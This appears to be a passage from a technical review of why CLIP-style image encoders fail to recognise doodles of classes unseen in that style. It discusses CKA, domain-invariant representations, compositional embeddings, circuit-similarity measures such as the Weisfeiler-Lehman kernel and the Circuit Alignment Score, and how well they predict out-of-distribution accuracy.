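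For the unseen classes, low similarity may be a result of the failure rather than its cause. If the model treats doodled lions like doodled suns, the average for "lion" moves towards the average for "sun", and CKA falls. Whatever makes the model confuse the two would then also explain the low similarity.

CKA has several known weaknesses, including a bias that appears when there are few samples and each has many features. The standard version then approaches 1 even for random, unrelated data (*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, 2024). Kempf and colleagues used an estimator that corrects this bias, but 15 classes are still a small sample. By comparison, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found stable values across random subsets of 10,000 ImageNet images. With a kernel that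 emphasises close neighbours, values varied a little more even at 30,000 images.

A few unusual points can also dominate the CKA score. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026), changing 2% of the points by a large enough amount brought CKA close to zero, although the other 98% were identical. Here, each point is an average over many images of one class, so a single class out of 15 makes up nearly 7% of the points. Averaging protects against odd individual drawings, but an odd class could still distort the score.

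CKA also doesn't reliably predict how networks behave. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested whether differences in CKA between networks trained from different random seeds matched differences in their behaviour on corrupted images. For 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, the rank correlations were between −0.15 and 0.16, where 0 means no relationship. The study compared different networks rather than domains within one network, so it doesn't contradict the doodle result, but it does suggest that inferring from a low CKA that a model will fail is risky.

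None of these problems would explain why doodles in particular rank lowest, and they rank lowest with two different kernels. The ranking of the domains is therefore fairly convincing, but the size of the gap for the 15 unseen classes is much less certain.

### Assembly diagrams and video

Much newer image encoders also represent drawings and real footage differently. *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) tests whether models can match the wordless diagrams in IKEA manuals with videos of people assembling the furniture. In these models, a layer called the projector passes image features from an image encoder to a language model.

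For four models, the study compared 113 diagrams with video of the same assembly steps. The table's last column gives each model's accuracy at choosing, from four options, the diagram that matches a video. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | CKA in the image encoder | CKA after the projector | Matching accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.006 | 0.137 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.001 | 0.235 | 53.1 |
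| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.006 | 0.105 | 57.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.101 | 0.075 | 39.4 |

The encoders arrange the diagrams and the videos in almost unrelated ways. The small sample can't explain the low CKA, because the standard formula is biased upward in small samples. The video frame most similar to a diagram, out of 2,546 frames, came from the right step at most 5.3% of the time.

Still, all four models matched videos to diagrams well above chance, and the model with the highest CKA in its encoder was the least accurate. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but a model can evidently connect a drawing with a real scene even when its CKA is near zero.

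The main difficulty may be the video rather than the style of the drawings. In three of the four encoders, a linear classifier did little better than chance at telling whether two video frames came from the same step. If an encoder hardly represents the assembly step, CKA will be low however the manual depicts it. When Liu and colleagues replaced the diagrams with written descriptions, matching accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 points across 17 models. They concluded that understanding the video limited the models more than understanding the diagrams did.

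Their explanation assumes that diagrams and video frames share few visual features, a premise much like the one about doodles. As with the doodles, the measurements are of the models, not the images.

### When aligned embeddings still fail

Many domain adaptation methods try to help a model generalise by bringing domains together inside it. They train an encoder to make the source and target domains indistinguishable while a classifier learns from labelled source images. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved that this isn't enough, using an example in which each "image" is a single number.

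| | Source domain | Target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | evenly spread from −1 to 0 | evenly spread from 1 to 2 |
| Class 1 | above −½ | below 1½ |
| What the encoder does | adds 1 | subtracts 1 |
| Encoded inputs | evenly spread from 0 to 1 | evenly spread from 0 to 1 |
| Class 1 after encoding | above ½ | below ½ |

Before encoding, one rule is right in both domains: an input belongs to class 1 if it lies between −½ and 1½. After encoding, the domains are perfectly aligned, but every position means class 1 in one domain and class 0 in the other. Any classifier $h$ that works on the encoded inputs is therefore wrong in exactly one domain at each position, so

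$$\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h) = 1$$

A classifier that makes no errors on the source domain misclassifies every example in the target domain. In the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, the distance between the domains is now zero, but $\lambda$ has risen from 0 to 1, as in the example of the two offices and their stamps.

Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the combined error when class proportions differ between the two domains. Suppose alignment is perfect, so the encoded domains are identical, and 90% of source images but only 10% of target images show lions. Any classifier then answers "lion" for the same fraction $q$ of images in both domains. Its error is at least $|0.9 - q|$ in the source domain and at least $|0.1 - q|$ in the target domain, which add up to at least 0.8. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020)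 concludes more generally that better alignment makes the combined error worse when class proportions differ.

The mixtures with doodles include photographs of 345 classes but doodles of only 330. If training made the photograph and doodle embeddings indistinguishable, doodles of other classes would have to lie where photographs of a class without doodles, such as lions, lie. CLIP's loss doesn't require this, but the possibility is a reason not to treat closer embeddings alone as progress. The model with style-neutral captions had closer embeddings and still recognised under 1% of the unseen classes.

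For a fixed readout to classify doodled lions correctly, their representations must fall on the lion side of the class boundaries. Neither aligning the domains as a whole nor aligning the classes covered in training ensures this. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) reached a similar conclusion at the same time and points out that a learned representation may predict the class better in the source domain than in the target domain.

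### Embeddings that add up

Domains may not need to overlap in the embedding at all. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, worked out what embeddings must look like if a linear readout trained on some combinations of concepts is to work on all of them. In the doodle case, the concepts would be class and style. They set three requirements:

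- **Divisibility:** the readout has a region of the embedding space for every combination.
- **Transferability:** after training on any permitted set of combinations, the readout classifies all combinations correctly.
- **Stability:** training on a different permitted set leads to the same predicted probabilities.

They proved that these requirements force the embedding of a combination $c$ to be a sum with one part for each of the $k$ concepts:

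$$\mathbf{z}_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{u}_{i,c_i}, \qquad (\mathbf{u}_{i,1} - \mathbf{u}_{i,0}) \perp (\mathbf{u}_{j,1} - \mathbf{u}_{j,0}) \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

Here $c_i$ is the value of concept $i$, either 0 or 1, and $\mathbf{u}_{i,c_i}$ is the part this value contributes. The second condition means that changes to different concepts move the embedding in perpendicular directions.

Suppose photographs of lions lie at (1, 0), photographs of the sun at (−1, 0) and doodles of the sun at (−1, 3). If turning a photograph into a doodle always adds (0, 3), doodles of lions lie at (1, 3). The first number identifies the class in both styles, even though the styles are far apart, so a readout that uses only this number can classify doodled lions without training on any.

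The proof depends on how the readout learns. With logistic loss and classes that a linear boundary can separate, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin. Stability then requires every training point to lie on the edge of that margin, so changing an image's style can't change its distance from the class boundary. It follows that each concept contributes a fixed shift and that these shifts are at right angles to each other.

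The result assumes that every concept has two values and that the encoder is fixed, so only the readout learns. It covers two rules for the training sets. Under the first, the model must generalise from every set containing one more than half of the combinations. Under the second, it must generalise from every set made up of one starting combination and the $k$ combinations that differ from it in a single concept. With two classes and two styles, both rules give three of the four combinations, as in the example with photographs and sketches of cats and dogs. In the same setting, embeddings with this structure are also sufficient for compositional generalisation.

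Uselis and colleagues describe stability as an idealisation. The fixed encoder is a big simplification for the doodle case, because the encoder was never trained on a doodled lion. The theorem shows where the encoder would have to place one, but not whether ordinary training would lead it to do so.

To see how closely existing models fit, they estimated each part $\mathbf{u}_{i,j}$ by averaging all embeddings that share a concept value, after subtracting the overall average. They then measured how much of the variation the sums account for:

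$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c \lVert \mathbf{z}_c - \sum_i \mathbf{u}_{i,c_i} \rVert^2}{\sum_c \lVert \mathbf{z}_c \rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 would mean the embeddings add up perfectly. The embeddings were first restricted to the directions the readout uses, then rescaled so that a few strong directions wouldn't dominate. Models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families (DINO learns from images without captions) scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The sums account for roughly half the variation.

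The directions for different concepts are also close to perpendicular in trained models. Their average cosine similarity was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained model.

Uselis and colleagues trained readouts on 10% of the combinations in a dataset and tested them on combinations they hadn't seen. On all three datasets, models whose embeddings added up better (a higher $R^2$) were more accurate. This is a correlation between existing models, and a model that is better overall could score higher on both measures. The datasets vary properties such as shape, position, size and colour, which is quite different from varying drawing style. Showing that CLIP fails on doodles because class and style don't add up would take a separate test.

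This account helps to interpret the CKA result. If each embedding were exactly the sum of a class vector and a domain vector, going from photographs to doodles would add the same vector to every class. CKA subtracts the average over classes, which removes that vector, so its value would be 1 no matter how far apart the domains were. The low value for doodles therefore means that their classes are arranged differently, which is more of a problem than a constant offset. But the theorem applies only to the embedding that the readout receives, and the doodle classes could in principle take on the same arrangement as the photograph classes after the middle layers.

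### How style gets mixed into class features

A network can mix style and class even when style doesn't help predict the class. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Feature Contamination* for a two-layer ReLU network trained on two-class data. The data have core features, which predict the class in every domain, and background features, which don't predict it in any.

During training, each neuron comes to respond mainly to one class. Only images that activate a neuron change its weights, so the weight on a background feature $j$ changes in proportion to

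$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{1}_{\text{own class}} - \mathbf{1}_{\text{other class}})\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{active}}\,z_j\big]$$

where $z_j$ is the strength of the feature and each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the two classes are equally common, $z_j$ averages 0.5, and the neuron is active for 90% of its own class and 10% of the other. The result is about ½ × (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.2, so the neuron picks up the background feature. In a linear network, every image counts equally and the two classes cancel out, so this doesn't happen.

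Shared features can cause failures when the image domain changes. A neuron that detects manes might also have learned to respond to colourfulness, which almost all photographs have. A doodle has no colour, so the neuron may stay inactive even if the outline of the mane is there. This would be a model-side failure, because the network has tied a useful feature to one that doodles lack.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training on diverse data leaves background features in the model but makes it represent them linearly, so that they interfere less with the core features. For preliminary evidence, they compared CLIP with an ordinary classifier on PACS, a dataset with seven classes in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained the classifier on the first three styles and fitted CLIP's readout to the same three.

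| Image encoder | Error in identifying the domain (%) | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.06 | 91.59 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 85.67 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 1.02 | 76.47 |

The embeddings that worked best on sketches also let a linear classifier identify the domain most accurately. We would expect the opposite if generalisation depended on making domains indistinguishable. However, the comparison includes only three models, and the classifier identified the domain 99% of the time even with the worst of them.

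CLIP had probably also seen many sketches in training. Zhang and colleagues set this possibility aside because of the earlier study that pruned LAION, but that pruning had left most renditions in the dataset.

Another of their experiments shows that a network can learn to approximate CLIP's embeddings in its training domains without learning to process a new domain as CLIP does. They trained a new ResNet-50 to reproduce CLIP's embeddings of clipart, paintings and photographs from 40 DomainNet classes. With a readout fitted to those three domains, the copy was 9 points less accurate than CLIP within them (77.9% against 87.0%) and 18 points less accurate on sketches (64.8% against 82.6%).

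### Training a model to separate style from class

Son and colleagues tested the idea directly by changing how CLIP is fine-tuned. Their method, CLIP-DCA, trains the image encoder to encode more information about an image's domain, while training the classification output not to use that information. It adds a second linear output, the domain head, to the encoder alongside the existing class output.

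The domain head learned about style from generated images. LLaVA, a model that handles both images and text, suggested 512 styles, such as pixel art, and an image generator made eight images in each style, 4,096 in all, from prompts without class names. LLaVA also described the styles, and the domain head was trained to match its output to these descriptions.

A separate loss keeps the two outputs apart:

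$$\ell_d = \sum_i (\mathbf{x}_i \cdot \mathbf{y}_i)^2$$

For image $i$, $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the class output and $\mathbf{y}_i$ is the domain output, each scaled to length 1. The loss is zero when the two are at right angles. This arrangement resembles the geometry that Uselis and colleagues derived. A similar term separates the class output from the text embedding of the style description. After training, classification uses only the class output.

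The table gives average accuracy on 33 datasets for the CLIP model that had unlearned DomainNet and for the models fine-tuned from it. All the fine-tuned models were trained on ImageNet and the set of 595,000 captioned images.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 45.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.0 |
| Fine-tuning that makes domains indistinguishable | 47.5 |
| Domain descriptions, no separation | 49.1 |
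| Domain descriptions with separation | 50.8 |
| Full CLIP-DCA | 52.1 |

Making the domains indistinguishable gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning. Son and colleagues attribute this to the encoder forgetting useful features it learned in pre-training. Making the model more aware of the domain had almost no effect by itself, but results improved once training also separated domain information from class information. The full method adds LLaVA's internal activations as another training signal for the text encoder. Without the separation loss, that signal didn't help either, and accuracy stayed at 49.0%.

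These results are better evidence than the correlations, because Son and colleagues changed the training and measured the effect. They don't quite establish that a model must represent domains before it can classify images independently of them, since no run used the separation loss without the domain descriptions. DomainNet isn't among the 33 datasets, so there is no result for doodles. When training started from the original CLIP weights, every method that retrained the whole network, including CLIP-DCA, did worse than plain CLIP on the datasets least like ImageNet. On those datasets, separating style from class only reduced the harm done by fine-tuning.

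## Shared circuits inside the model

Two groups of images can produce similar activations through different neurons, so comparing activations doesn't show which parts of a model produced them. Kempf and colleagues therefore also extracted the circuit the model uses for each class in each domain and measured how similar these circuits are. They call this mechanistic similarity.

All the circuits come from the image encoder of one model, which was trained on all domains with style-neutral captions. This model recognised nearly half of the doodles from the 330 seen classes and almost none from the other 15.

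### How much a neuron contributes

The indirect effect of a neuron is the change in the model's output when we overwrite that neuron's activation and let the later layers respond. Kempf and colleagues overwrite it with zero, which silences the neuron:

$$\text{IE}(n) = m_c\big(I \mid \text{do}(a_n = 0)\big) - m_c(I)$$

Here $m_c(I)$ is the model's score for class $c$ on image $I$, before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. $\text{do}(a_n = 0)$ means we set the activation of neuron $n$ to zero, whatever the earlier layers computed. If setting a neuron's activation to zero lowers the score for "lion" from 8 to 5, the neuron's indirect effect is −3.

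An exact calculation would need a separate run of the model for every neuron. Kempf and colleagues instead used an approximation based on integrated gradients, which needs only the slope of the score, meaning how fast it changes as the activation changes. If the neuron's normal activation is $a$, the approximation is

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(n) = -\,a\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} m_c'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{N}\,a\right)$$

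where $m_c'(u)$ is the slope when the activation is $u$, and $N = 10$. (The printed formula leaves out the factor $1/N$, which makes no difference to the ranking of neurons.)

Averaging ten slopes helps when a neuron's effect levels off. Suppose the score for "lion" rises one for one with a neuron's activation until the activation reaches 0.9, then stays flat, and the neuron's normal activation is 2. Silencing the neuron lowers the score by 0.9, but the slope at 2 is zero, so an estimate from that slope alone would be zero. Of the ten evenly spaced points from 0 to 1.8, five lie on the rising part, so the average slope is 0.5 and the estimate is −2 × 0.5 = −1.0, close to the true change of −0.9.

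### From neurons to a graph

Kempf and colleagues used the 10% most important neurons in each layer as the nodes of the circuit. For each node, they estimated how strongly neurons in earlier layers affect its activation and kept the three strongest incoming connections. They built one graph for each combination of the 345 classes and six domains, 2,070 in total.

The simplest way to compare two circuits is to count the neurons they share. The Jaccard index divides the number of neurons in both circuits by the number in at least one:

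$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two circuits each contain 10 of a layer's 100 neurons and share 4 of them, then 16 neurons are in at least one circuit, and the index is 4/16 = 0.25. Kempf and colleagues calculated this index for each layer.

The Jaccard index ignores connections, so they also used the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, a standard method for comparing graphs. Every node starts with a label. In each round, it gets a new label made from its own label and those of its neighbours, so after several rounds a label describes a larger part of the graph. The kernel counts how often each label occurs in the two graphs, multiplies the counts and adds up the products:

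$$k(G, G') = \sum_r \phi_r(G)\cdot\phi_r(G'), \qquad \text{similarity} = k(G, G')\,\big/\,\sqrt{k(G, G)\;k(G', G')}$$

The list $\phi_r(G)$ contains the label counts of graph $G$ after round $r$. Dividing by the square root gives a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means all the counts match.

In an invented example, two circuits for "lion" each have four neurons, named after what they detect. In the photograph circuit, "ear" and "mane" feed into "head", and "head" feeds into "lion". The doodle circuit is the same, except that "mane" is not connected to "head". In this example, a node's neighbours are the neurons that feed into it.

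| Neuron | Inputs, photographs | Inputs, doodles | Same label at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ear | none | none | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| mane | none | none | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| head | ear, mane | ear | yes | no | no | no |
| lion | head | head | yes | yes | no | no |

The Jaccard index is 1 because both circuits have the same neurons. For the kernel, there are 4 matching labels at the start and 3, 2 and 2 in the three rounds that follow, for a total of 11. The missing connection changes the label of "head" in the first round and that of "lion" in the second. Comparing either circuit with itself would give 16, so the similarity is 11/16, or about 0.69. Kempf and colleagues also used three rounds.

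### The result for doodles

Doodles share the fewest neurons with other domains, particularly for the 15 unseen classes. They also have the lowest similarity under the kernel. The table gives each domain's average similarity to the others.

| Domain | All classes | The 330 classes | The 15 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.278 |
| Real | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.272 |
| Sketch | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.275 |
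| Painting | 0.266 | 0.265 | 0.274 |
| Infograph | 0.246 | 0.246 | 0.258 |
| Quickdraw | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.211 |

Kempf and colleagues conclude that a model needs to share enough features and circuits between domains to generalise. The ranking fits this, but the differences are fairly small. Over all classes, doodles are 0.028 below infographs, which are 0.035 below clipart.

For the 15 classes, the gap between doodles and infographs widens to 0.047, because the score for infographs rises by 0.012 and the score for doodles falls by 0.007. But this model had seen infographs of all 345 classes, so their score can only have risen because these 15 classes differ from the rest. The smaller change for doodles could easily have the same cause. The kernel therefore gives little evidence that unseen classes share less circuitry than seen ones.

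Doodles were also the only domain with classes missing from this model's training data, which might have lowered their similarity regardless of what the images look like. The model did train on doodles of the 330 seen classes, and their circuits were still the least similar, with a score of 0.218. This is only partial evidence against that explanation, because leaving out 15 classes could affect how the model treats the whole domain. A better check would be to extract circuits from the model trained without sketches of the 15 classes. If sketches then ranked lowest, the missing classes would be the likelier cause.

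The model often recognises doodles of seen classes, even though their similarity (0.218) is almost the same as that of doodles it almost never recognises (0.211). Kempf and colleagues suspect that the model has a separate doodle circuit, which would explain the difference in recognition because it would work only for classes with doodles in the training data. If so, low similarity matters only when the model has to rely on what it learned in other domains.

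### What counts as a low score

Two unrelated circuits would still overlap by chance. For example, two random selections of 100 neurons from a layer of 1,000 have about 10 neurons in common and 190 in at least one, so their Jaccard index is about 0.05.

The kernel also needs a baseline, which depends on the starting labels, and the method's description doesn't specify them. If each label identifies an individual neuron, two random selections share 10% of their starting labels and almost none after that. Counting the starting labels and three rounds, the score would be about 0.1/4 = 0.025. If each label identifies only the layer, many unrelated neurons match and the baseline could be much higher.

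Random selections are also too weak a baseline, because some neurons may affect the score of every class and so appear in every circuit. A stricter baseline would compare circuits for different classes, such as photographed lions and doodled saxophones. Suppose different classes score 0.20. Doodles then exceed the baseline by 0.018 and the other domains by 0.068 on average, so doodles have only about a quarter as much class-specific sharing. If different classes instead score 0.02, the excess is 0.198 for doodles and 0.248 for the others, so doodles have 80% as much. Only the larger gap, in the first case, would be a good explanation for a near-total failure.

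### Does similarity go with success?

If shared circuits explain generalisation, models should generalise better to domains with more similar circuits. Kempf and colleagues don't make this comparison across domains, but it can be made from their figures. The last two columns repeat the earlier measures for the mixture of all domains: its share of the upper bound, and how much of the gap between the photographs-only model and the upper bound it closes.

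| Domain | Circuit similarity | Share of the upper bound | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 0.281 | 75% | 45% |
| Sketch | 0.273 | 63% | 35% |
| Painting | 0.266 | 83% | 6% |
| Infograph | 0.246 | 68% | 13% |
| Quickdraw | 0.218 | 3% | 2% |

The rank correlation between circuit similarity and the share of the upper bound is 0 for the first four domains and 0.5 with Quickdraw included, where 1 means the two rankings agree exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Quickdraw's doodles come last on both measures, but among the domains where CLIP does reasonably well, those with more similar circuits don't tend to reach a higher share.

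The result is different for the other measure, the gap closed. Its rank correlation with circuit similarity is 0.8 for the four domains and 0.9 for all five. The gap closed leaves out what the model could already do after training on photographs, so the correlation might mean that shared circuits matter for using the other drawn styles. But with only four domains, a correlation of at least 0.8 would occur one time in six even if the rankings were unrelated.

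Both calculations also combine measurements from different models. The accuracy on sketches comes from a model trained without sketches of the 15 classes, whereas the circuit similarity for sketches comes from a model trained with them. A proper test would measure accuracy and circuit similarity in the same model.

Kempf and colleagues do not specify how much sharing is sufficient. For these scores to separate success from failure, the threshold would have to lie between 0.218 and 0.246, but the experiment provides no independent evidence for placing it there.

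### What a circuit graph can miss

Two circuits can share a neuron without sharing a feature, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues, for example, found one that responds to both cats and cars. Such a neuron might support "lion" in photographs because it detects a face, and in doodles because it responds to some unrelated shape. Sparse-autoencoder features are meant to avoid this problem. Kempf and colleagues adapted code written for circuits of these features, but used individual neurons as nodes.

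Separate neurons can also perform the same function, like the two sets of outline detectors in the earlier example of a network that splits images by colour. Low similarity would then make the domains seem to share less than they do.

The graphs also leave out how strongly each neuron activates. The same ear and head neurons may matter most for both photographed and doodled lions, yet respond so weakly to the doodles that the model predicts another class. The two circuits could then match perfectly even though the model recognises only the photographs.

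For unseen doodle classes, it isn't clear what the circuit represents. The circuit for "lion" consists of the neurons that most affect the "lion" score on doodles of lions, but the model gives nearly all of these doodles a different label. The circuit may therefore look unusual because the model fails, even if something else caused the failure.

Silencing one neuron at a time can also miss neurons that stand in for each other, because silencing either one changes little and both seem unimportant. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, found this problem in attention heads, the components of a Transformer that move information between parts of its input. In 80% of cases, no single head in the model LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score. They also object to replacing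 activations with zero, an arbitrary value that a model may never encounter in normal use, and used an average value instead. With a zero baseline, a neuron that is equally active for every image can seem important for all classes and domains, which would make circuits look more alike than they are.

The choice of images also affects the extracted circuit. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, measured this effect by extracting circuits from different random subsets of the same domain. ("OOD" means "out-of-distribution", or unlike the training data.) On DomainNet, the dissimilarity between these circuits averaged 0.142, compared with 0.559 between circuits from different domains. When they subtracted this within-domain noise from the difference between domains, the remainder was still larger than the noise for 44 of their 48 models.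 The four exceptions did worst on infographs and doodles.

These figures come from other models and another kernel, so they don't apply directly to Kempf and colleagues' scores, but they do suggest a check. Noise tends to make circuits look less similar, and averaging over hundreds of classes does not remove that bias. If doodle circuits are noisier than others, their measured similarity will be too low. Splitting each class's doodles in two and comparing the resulting circuits would show how much of the 0.050 gap between doodles and the other domains comes from noise.

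### The Circuit Alignment Score

Banerjee and colleagues also developed a measure that includes the missing comparison between classes. Their Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) compares every class's circuit in one domain with every class's circuit in another. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in the first domain and the circuit for class $j$ in the second. With $c$ classes,

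$$\text{CAS} = \frac{S_{11} + S_{22} + \dots + S_{cc}}{c} \;-\; \frac{\text{sum of every } S_{ij} \text{ with } i \neq j}{c^2 - c}$$

The first term is the average similarity for the same class, and the second is the average for different classes. Suppose the similarity between photographs and sketches is 0.6 for lions, 0.5 for saxophones, and 0.2 and 0.3 for the pairs that mix the two classes. The CAS is then 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30. If the network used much the same neurons for everything, all four similarities might be 0.6. The CAS would then be 0, even though the average same-class similarity would be higher than 0.55.

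Banerjee and colleagues tested the score on 48 image classifiers, one for each combination of four architectures, four training methods and three regularisation settings. One training method was ordinary supervised training, and the other three encourage a model to rely on what its training domains have in common. For each classifier, they froze a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new readout and small added layers called adapters. The circuits consist of adapter neurons, plus attention heads in the Transformer, so they don't cover the early layers that detect edges and textures.

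Each classifier was trained on all but one of a dataset's domains. Banerjee and colleagues calculated the CAS between each classifier's training domains and checked whether classifiers with a higher score were more accurate on the domain left out. The table gives the rank correlation of CAS and two alternatives with that accuracy. The Office-Home dataset has 65 object classes in four domains.

| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
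|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on unused images from the training domains | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

These are strong correlations, especially since the score uses no images from the domain left out. The DomainNet value is a little uncertain, because the figures for its six domains average 0.76, not 0.79, and a separate analysis of noise starts from 0.725. Quickdraw has the lowest figure, at 0.68. Among classifiers trained with one method, those with similar scores differed by up to 15 points in accuracy on doodles.

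CAS predicts differences in accuracy even among classifiers that share a training method or an architecture. Banerjee and colleagues report correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 when they compare architectures under a fixed training method, and 0.91 to 0.95 when they fix the architecture. Without these comparisons, the correlation across 48 classifiers could simply reflect one training method that improves both circuits and accuracy, and CAS might identify little besides the training method.

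The comparison with CKA is harder to judge because the main text describes calculating CKA on numerical summaries of the circuits, while the appendix describes using activations from the second-to-last layer. Kempf and colleagues instead compared class averages in the middle layers, so the 0.58 doesn't measure how well their CKA results would predict generalisation.

CAS supports the broader idea that models tend to generalise better when they use more of the same class-specific circuitry across domains. But it ranks different models on the same domain, whereas the doodle result ranks domains within one model. Unlike CLIP, none of the 48 classifiers was trained on captions.

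### An assumption behind the ranking

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that their score recovers the true ranking of models as the number of domains grows. Let $m$ be the true average difference in CAS between two models and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference from one domain to another. With $M$ randomly chosen domains, the probability of putting the two models in the wrong order is at most

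$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M\,m^2}$$

If $m$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.1, the bound is one third for three domains and 1% for a hundred. PACS provides only three training domains at a time and DomainNet five, and these domains are not a random sample.

More importantly, the bound applies to the ranking by CAS, not by accuracy. To connect the two, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a model with higher average accuracy across domains always has a higher average CAS. They don't prove this, but cite the correlations as evidence that it holds approximately. The proof shows that the error from using only a few domains shrinks as more are added, but whether circuits predict accuracy at all is still an empirical question, and the evidence for it is the correlations.

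One result suggests that CAS captures more than alignment between domains. With a single training domain, CAS compared circuits only within that domain, so it contained no information about sharing between domains. Its rank correlation with accuracy on new domains was still about 0.39 to 0.52. Models that use more distinct circuits for different classes therefore seem to generalise better, even when the score includes no comparison between domains.

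### Can a perfect model use different circuits?

To support their assumption, Banerjee and colleagues offer a proof for the extreme case of a model that is right about every image in every domain. They argue that such a model must have similar circuits for the same class across domains.

This is hard to reconcile with their objection to CKA. They point out that a large network can compute the same function through different neurons, and that CKA can't detect the difference because the resulting activations are the same. If different circuits can compute the same function, a model could use one circuit for photographs and another for sketches and still classify all of them correctly. The earlier example of a network with separate branches for coloured and grey images would do this if its training data included sketches of every class.

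The proof requires the two domains to have some images in common for every class. The network processes an image the same way whichever domain we assign it to, so both circuits include the path for each shared image. Photographs and doodles have no images in common, so the proof doesn't cover them.

It also allows the circuits to differ elsewhere, as long as the differences don't affect the answers. A similarity measure that ignores such differences has the blind spot that Banerjee and colleagues criticise in CKA, but one that detects them can give a perfectly accurate model a low score. The kernels Banerjee and colleagues use compare nodes and connections, so they will generally detect these differences.

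High accuracy in two domains thus doesn't require shared circuits when the model has learned every class in both. The case for shared circuits is stronger when a class is missing from one domain's training data, as with the 15 doodle classes, because the model then has to reuse something it learned elsewhere. The tests of CAS on domains left out of training resemble this case more closely than the proof does.

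### Do more different images lead to more different circuits?

The two-part explanation also claims that the model has few shared circuits because the images have little in common. Banerjee and colleagues provide some evidence on this link. Averaged over their 48 classifiers, the CAS between pairs of PACS domains follows the order one would expect from looking at the images:

| Pair of domains | CAS | CKA |
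|---|---|---|
| Art paintings and photographs | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Art paintings and cartoons | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Cartoons and photographs | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Art paintings and sketches | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Cartoons and sketches | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Photographs and sketches | 0.28 | 0.77 |

CKA is lowest for art paintings and photographs, arguably the most similar pair. This is a reason for caution about its ranking of doodles, although the kernel also ranked doodles lowest.

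In a further experiment, Banerjee and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion XL with two add-ons, one for the style of paintings and one for photographs. By increasing the strength of the photograph add-on, they made images that went gradually from painted to photorealistic while keeping the same content, such as a dog in a particular pose. They trained networks of four architectures on these images and compared the circuits with those for the original paintings. CAS fell steadily as the images became more photographic, for every architecture and all three kernels they tried.

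This is better evidence than a comparison of existing domains, because the change in style was deliberate and the content stayed largely the same. But it doesn't adequately test the doodle explanation. Banerjee and colleagues seem to have trained separate networks for each mixture of styles, so the result may not describe how one network handles two styles at once. They also didn't measure which features the images shared. A change from brush strokes to photographic texture can alter a circuit even if the outline still identifies the dog. The experiment makes it more plausible that visual differences lead to different circuits, but it doesn't show that a lack of useful shared features is the reason.

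### Other predictors based on a model's internals

Before CAS, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, proposed using circuits in Vision Transformers to predict how well the models generalise. They argue that common alternatives, such as a model's confidence, are unreliable because they are based only on the model's outputs. *Inside-Out* introduces two measures: Dependency Depth Bias, for choosing a model before deployment, and the Circuit Shift Score, for monitoring one afterwards. Unlike CAS, both need unlabelled images from the new domain.

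Banerjee and colleagues compared all three on Vision Transformers. The table gives rank correlations with accuracy.

| Measure | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency Depth Bias | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Circuit Shift Score | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

The Circuit Shift Score did best on PACS, but it had an advantage because it also uses validation data from unfamiliar domains for calibration. All three were least accurate on DomainNet, the only one of these datasets with doodles. *Inside-Out* used PACS, Camelyon17 (where the domains are hospitals) and Terra Incognita (where they are camera locations) to choose models before deployment. Circuits may therefore help predict failures unrelated to drawing style.

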